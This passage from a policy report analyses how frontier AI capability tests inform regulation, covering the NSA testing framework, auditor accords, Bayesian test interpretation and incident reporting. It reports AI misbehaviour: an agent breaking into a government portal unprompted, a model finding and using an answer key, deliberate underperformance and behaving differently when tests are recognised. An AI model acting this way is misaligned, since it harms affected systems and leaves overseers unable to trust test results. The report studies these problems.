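The NSA is justified in keeping its tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do badly on them, and adversaries would learn which attacks worry it most. Keeping the definitions and the rules for choosing partners secret is harder to defend. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller AI companies did not know which models the framework covered or who would get early access. By comparison, CISA publishes the questions that determine how quickly an agency must fix a flaw, and attackers gain little from reading them.

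Federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework by early September, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how well the testing works. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to many developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model. The NSA decides whether a model is dangerous, but it also has its own reasons to want dangerous models. It was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American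 military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that research centres already working for the Pentagon assess the models, since they can handle secrets and take no money from developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra review would take time and money, but it could catch mistakes while keeping the tests secret.

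### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a broader safety accord, which was not legally binding and set no dates. A White House task force on AI formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to agree on deadlines.

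By 31 December each company must have an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

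Outside auditors could provide a check that was missing in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each decided alone whether its model needed stronger safeguards. Their usefulness will depend on what they can see and whether they can publish it. The companies will choose their own auditors, who may be reluctant to risk losing a client. The companies will also hire auditors before the control standards are due, so the first ones may start work without an agreed standard.

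### What happened to the predicted harm

Anthropic had warned in April that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users. By early December other developers had models with similar abilities, and Anthropic had opened a permanent scheme with three levels of access for security professionals. No government had publicly blamed a disaster on a model of this kind.

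Attackers were exploiting software flaws more often. In Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, summarised in Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of cases and with stolen passwords in 13%, and flaws were the most common way in for the first time. But the survey was published by June, so most of those breaches must have happened before Mythos Preview existed. The attackers who exploited PHP in October may have learned of the flaw from its fix. If so, AI had given defenders the first chance to act, and some of them were too slow.

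AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, caused some of the harm without instructions from an attacker. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In September Anthropic disclosed another hacking incident involving AI, which CBS News called the fourth of its kind. The April tests had measured what a model could do when told to attack, and were not designed to show how often a model would break into a system without being asked.

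The response may also have caused harm. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within a week, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The government said it had no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Several seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

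*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes former security officials who warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes downtime more likely. Nobody has shown how many of the November outages came from hurried patching, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to the April warning. But under the break-even rule, the cost of a measure includes the damage it does when it goes wrong. An agency that patches a thousand flaws in three days instead of a month has less time to find any patch that would bring down its network.

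As with the FDA's security alerts, the lack of a disaster has two possible explanations. The warning may have been a false alarm, or the danger may have been real but averted because software makers fixed thousands of flaws while few outsiders had access to the model.

Suppose an official thought in April that there was a 50% chance the danger was real, and that even a real danger had an 80% chance of causing no disaster by December because defenders had a head start. Eight months without a disaster should lower the official's estimate only to 44%. If nobody had taken precautions, and a real danger had only a 30% chance of causing no disaster in that time, the estimate should fall to 23%. The more officials believe the precautions reduced the risk, the less they can conclude from the absence of a disaster.

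Better evidence could come from whether attackers try to exploit flaws that Project Glasswing's partners have already fixed. Before AI tools, researchers estimated that 5.7% to 20% of flaws were independently rediscovered each year. At those rates, outsiders would find 570 to 2,000 of the project's first 10,000 flaws within a year, and probably more with AI. Not all of those outsiders would be attackers, and some organisations will not have installed the patches. But if investigators often catch attackers trying to exploit the fixed flaws, that would be good evidence that the head start prevented real attacks. If they rarely do, the false-alarm explanation becomes more likely, though attackers may have avoided flaws they knew to be fixed.

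## What carries over to tests of dangerous AI capabilities

Officials still cannot tell whether the warning about Claude Mythos Preview was a false alarm. Most of the older cases left similar doubts.

| Case | Evidence | Who checked it | Threshold | First action | Reversible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Calculated orbit | Three centres | 1% chance of impact | Warning to governments | Yes | False alarm, little harm |
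| Lead in petrol | Exposure studies | Judges, for a rational basis | "Will endanger" health | Gradual reduction | Yes | Blood lead fell |
| Benzene at work | Studies of higher exposures | Judges, who found it lacking | Significant risk | Stricter limit | Yes | Struck down, readopted in 1987 |
| Antibiotics in feed | Theory and expert reports | Expert bodies, which disagreed | More than a hypothetical risk | Ban | Yes | Court upheld the ban |
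| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Six cases | FDA and CDC | No fixed number | Pause | Yes | Real reaction |
| Valsartan | Impurity, animal data | Regulators | One extra cancer per 100,000 | Recall | Yes, at a cost | No overall rise in cancer found |
| Jeep | Live demonstration | The manufacturer | Safety defect | Network block and recall | Yes | No known attack |
| 5G and altimeters | Laboratory tests | FAA, disputed by telecoms firms | None fixed | Limits on landings | Yes | No accident, signals still limited |
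| Unexploited software flaws | What an attack could do | CISA | Yes-or-no questions | Repair within three days | Usually | Too early to tell |
| Volt Typhoon | Observed intrusions | Several agencies and companies | Analysts' judgement | Public advice | Yes | No known disruption |
| Kaspersky | Access and Russian law | Nobody in public | Reasonable suspicion | Removal from federal systems | Yes | Misuse never publicly proved |
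| SHA-1 | Theoretical attack | Other cryptographers | Faster than trial and error | Phase-out | Yes | Collision found 12 years later |
| Secret weaknesses in codes | Withheld | British agency, method unstated | Not published | Advice to hurry replacement | Partly | Not yet known |
| Claude Opus 4 | Small trial and other tests | Deloitte, in part | "Cannot rule out" | Stronger safeguards | Yes | No clear uplift in a later laboratory trial |
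| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking tests | UK's AISI | None fixed | Access for defenders only | Yes | No known disaster |

Later evidence clearly confirmed the danger from lead, the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and SHA-1, and showed that the asteroid was a false alarm. In most of the other cases, either the precaution worked or there was little to prevent. The cases can't prove which rule works best, because nobody knows how the same threat would have turned out under a different rule, and because they mostly leave out threats that officials ignored. They are more useful for showing what limited the damage when officials were wrong.

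### Practices worth copying

Nearly every institution began with a step it could reverse. An AI developer or regulator can likewise start with further tests and a private warning, then add filters, then restrict access, and withhold the model only on strong evidence. The American government started near the most restrictive end of this range with its June 2026 licence rule for Anthropic's newest models.

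Independent checks were valuable when the checker could have reached a different answer. The FDA, for example, confirmed an investor's claim that pacemakers were vulnerable but rejected the investor's advice to patients. Outsiders cannot repeat the whole process of building a frontier AI model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But if the developer lets them, they can test a finished model much more cheaply, as AISI did with Mythos Preview.

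Thresholds fixed in advance also carry over to AI testing, particularly if they come in steps. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI that uses "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can halt its development or release.

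*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action. CISA reduced this problem for software flaws by asking yes-or-no questions. AI developers' thresholds are vaguer, and a developer can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Someone outside the company should have to agree to such a change.

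Security researchers' practice of disclosing flaws privately, with a deadline for publication, needs more adjustment. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability can tell the government and the likely victims first, as Anthropic told cryptographers about its lattice results two weeks before publication. But the deadline should depend on how soon other developers will reach the same ability, rather than on how long a maker needs for a repair. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend suggests that a secret of that kind will last months, not years. Some methods may have to stay secret for longer, but officials could still publish their decision and the type of evidence behind it by a set date. They have not done so for the June licence rule.

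Institutions also did better when they planned a review. The asteroid network announced which probabilities would prompt its next notice, and American vaccine advisers reconsidered the pause after ten days. Developers usually add safeguards without saying what evidence would let them remove them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, recommends tying reassessment to an observable event, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. For biological safeguards, the trigger could be the result of a new laboratory trial.

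### No background rate and no patch

American officials could recognise six blood clots as a warning because doctors knew roughly how rare such clots were without the vaccine. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often people try to make biological weapons, or how often they would succeed without AI. Most capability tests have no comparison group. Uplift trials do compare people who use AI with people who use only the internet, but they measure how well each group does a task, not how often anyone causes harm.

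Counting AI incidents will not quickly supply the missing rate. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out that the number of reports also depends on how many systems are in use, how late reports arrive and what interests the press. They used a public incident database to infer how the risk from self-driving cars was developing, then did the same with the reports that California requires from companies. The two sets of results agreed little more often than chance would predict (0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts reading the same data could recover some of what the statistics missed.

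Software makers can usually remove a flaw without breaking the rest of the program, but a model's dangerous ability often comes from the same skills that make it useful, as it did with Mythos Preview. Developers therefore try to block harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past these safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Defenders can at least repair the systems that hackers target, as Project Glasswing paid them to do, but nobody can make people immune to a new virus in three days. A warning about biological capabilities therefore gives less protection than an equally early warning about hacking, so the case for safeguards on the model itself is stronger for biology.

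### What a capability test can miss

Testers see only the abilities that their test draws out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a standard test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

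That model is now old, but newer sources describe the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test setup if it omits how testers prompted and equipped the model. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Developers can narrow the gap between test results and what a model can do by testing versions that do not refuse requests, a practice that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes.

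How much this matters depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart reason that testers checking for misuse have to find only what an attacker could find. Testers have a good chance of outdoing an amateur, but perhaps not a government, and they lose much of their advantage if someone steals the model. They may also have to test again after release, because users keep finding better ways to use the same model.

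Developers also run many of the tests themselves. They know the model best and can change it in ways outsiders cannot, but they lose money if a bad result delays a release. Outside review can catch some of what they miss. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR largely agreed with Anthropic but noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's tests had not caught. It suspected that the model had behaved better in those tests because it recognised that it was being tested.

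Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, their result does not show how often models wonder unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they act differently when they think they are.

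*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it, which made its score too high. In tests of dangerous abilities, testers worry more that a model will deliberately do badly and score too low. Bengio and colleagues say researchers have observed models doing this in experiments.

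Most of the evidence concerns how models behave, not what they can do, and it is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the runs that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. In one run, a model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" response to a test, then carried out the hazardous instruction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one team that found recognising a test had little effect on behaviour and another that found it made a model refuse more often.

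Some testers already consider the problem serious enough to withhold a verdict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports on its *Scheming research* page that it declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, reporting that an outside tester declined because the model seemed to recognise the test.

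Running the same tests more often does not show whether a model behaves differently outside them. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves perfectly in every test and badly in every real use, while the other behaves well half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mix of tests and real uses, both score 50%, although only the first behaves differently when tested. To tell them apart, testers have to compare behaviour in obvious tests with behaviour in realistic conditions.

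If a model demonstrates a dangerous capability without cheating, that is firm evidence of the capability, even if the model detected that it was being tested. Poor prompting and test detection therefore cast more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones.

### From a test result to a decision

Suppose that 5% of new models would be dangerous without extra safeguards. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 are dangerous, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

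**(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%**

The test has raised the probability of danger sixfold, but a flagged model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. Suppose also that the break-even rule justifies filtering the model's answers when the probability of danger is above 2%, and keeping the model off the market when it is above 40%.

| What the developer knows | Chance the model is dangerous | Use filters (2%)? | Withhold it (40%)? |
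|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% | Yes | No |
| One test flagged it | 30% | Yes | No |
| Two independent tests flagged it | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| It passed one test | 1.2% | No | No |
| It passed a test that detects only 40% of dangerous models | 3.4% | Yes | No |

If a test flags a model, that justifies adding filters but not withholding the model. The filters were already worthwhile before the test, so the developer should prepare them without waiting for the result. The test mainly helps the developer decide whether it can drop the filters or needs stronger measures.

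In the last row, the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, which could happen if the prompting is weak or the model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that passes still has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, so the filters should stay. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a safeguard by running a poor test.

A second alarm raises the probability to 77% only if the two tests err independently. If the developer runs both with similar questions and prompting, the tests will often make the same mistakes, and the second result adds little evidence. Because withholding a model is expensive, officials should want someone other than the developer to run the second test, using a different method.

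The rates of 80% and 10% are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Doctors can measure how well a screening test works by following patients to see who falls ill. AI testers have no collection of models known to have caused disasters, but they can make a partial substitute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes researchers who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it would with real users. Testers could build many such models and count how many they catch. However, a model built to hide an ability may be easier or harder to catch than one that learned to hide it by itself.

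### How much evidence should policy require?

Governments face the same uncertainty when they write rules for the whole industry. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Their report was meant to inform governments and recommends no particular policy.

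In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent severe harm from future AI models. He said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In an article that year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" measures.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Bommasani became one of the lead writers of their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report accepts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened, so a dangerous-capability demonstration can count. It proposes a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would publish information about their safety practices, outsiders would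 check it, and the law would protect employees who reported problems. Officials would be able to revise thresholds as the technology changed.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that demands too much evidence before acting may never get it. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers commonly advise them not to describe dangers in documents that a court might later see. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. The paper adds that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

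Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a model, and poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, report their own risk assessments or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues argue that poor evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals of this kind. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

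The two sides disagree less than it seems. Bommasani's high standard applied to highly committal measures, and Casper and colleagues accept that such measures may have to wait. But they criticise the 2024 article for setting research goals too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met, and for leaving out five authors' ties to companies. Those ties don't refute the article's argument, though they are a reason to read it carefully.

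There is still disagreement about which rules impose little burden. Registering a model takes some paperwork, and Casper and colleagues are right that little evidence should be enough to require it. Independent assessments require more, including skilled people, time and access to secret systems. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to assess risks, but this is more persuasive for the largest companies than for a small one with few staff. A government could begin with the largest developers, as California has done, and extend the duty to others if the first assessments prove useful.

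### Preparing without an agreed probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability for the risks of very advanced AI. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they write in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues. They favour resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model causes it. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include stronger infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats.

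Many of these resilience measures are useful even if the feared attack never comes, like the precautions against Volt Typhoon. But resilience costs money, and officials still have to make a rough guess about the danger when they decide how much to spend. It also works better for damage that can be reversed, such as the loss of hospital data that has been backed up, than for deaths in a pandemic. Defenders who have to fix thousands of systems also need to know when attackers will get a new ability, and capability tests can help them work that out.

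Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies, especially ones for which they have no good response, without first agreeing on the odds of a particular war. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for doing the same for AI threats. A government would collect very different scenarios, rather than rank threats by likelihood, and work out what it would need to be able to do in each. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, the government would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown.

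They criticise the British government's national risk assessment for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly likelihood below one in 100,000. The break-even rule supports this criticism. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million a year, so a measure that halved the risk would be worth up to $5 million a year. A fixed minimum likelihood rules out such a measure however little it costs. British planners ranked an influenza pandemic as their top risk from 2008 to 2020, but did not prepare for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19.

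The evidence for the new method is thin so far. In a pilot, the team rated only 13 of 65 government abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Quick mobilisation of institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But when the team counted only abilities that could decisively stop a crisis, quick mobilisation fell almost to the bottom and the power to contain a model already in use rose to the top. A government with limited money would still have to choose between these abilities, and ideas about likelihood would influence its choice. The method is best used to check whether anyone could carry out the response required at a threshold.

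### Reporting incidents

Adverse event reporting for AI would give governments a record of harm after release, much as spontaneous reporting does for drugs. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend making reports compulsory only for a narrow group of severe events and voluntary for the rest. They argue that a broad duty could discourage participation or overwhelm officials with poor reports.

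*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studied reporting in nine industries and found that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment. People do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports and keep the reporters' names secret. AI could use a similar arrangement for near misses, while serious harms would have to be reported to a regulator.

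Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. New York passed a law the next month. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers have 24 hours to report an incident in California if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours under New York's law. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

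A short deadline achieves little if the duty to report begins too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require developers to report an incident only after it has harmed someone. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the model. SB 53's clearest exception to the harm requirement is for a model that deceives its developer to escape control.

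Gomez and colleagues also found that the rules apply to incidents one at a time. A single fake sexual image may seem too minor to report, but at its peak xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour without the consent of the people shown. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause. Other harms never form a distinct event, so the researchers suggest watching for an abnormal change in their rate, as banks do with fraud. For example, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of a possible mental health emergency.

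They designed their own eight-part test to fill these gaps and tried it on ten incidents. Five qualified for international action, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Ten hand-picked incidents are too few to show how often the test would raise false alarms. But the ricin case shows that even a test designed to catch early warnings can screen out one that many officials would want to see.

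The paper's most useful idea for threats with no past incidents comes from public health, where countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues would treat a model's help with a biological weapon, or the theft of a model, in the same way. Governments could also require developers to report, before release, any model that crossed a threshold on certain tests. Weak evidence would be enough to require a confidential report, because reporting is a small burden and commits nobody to a further step.
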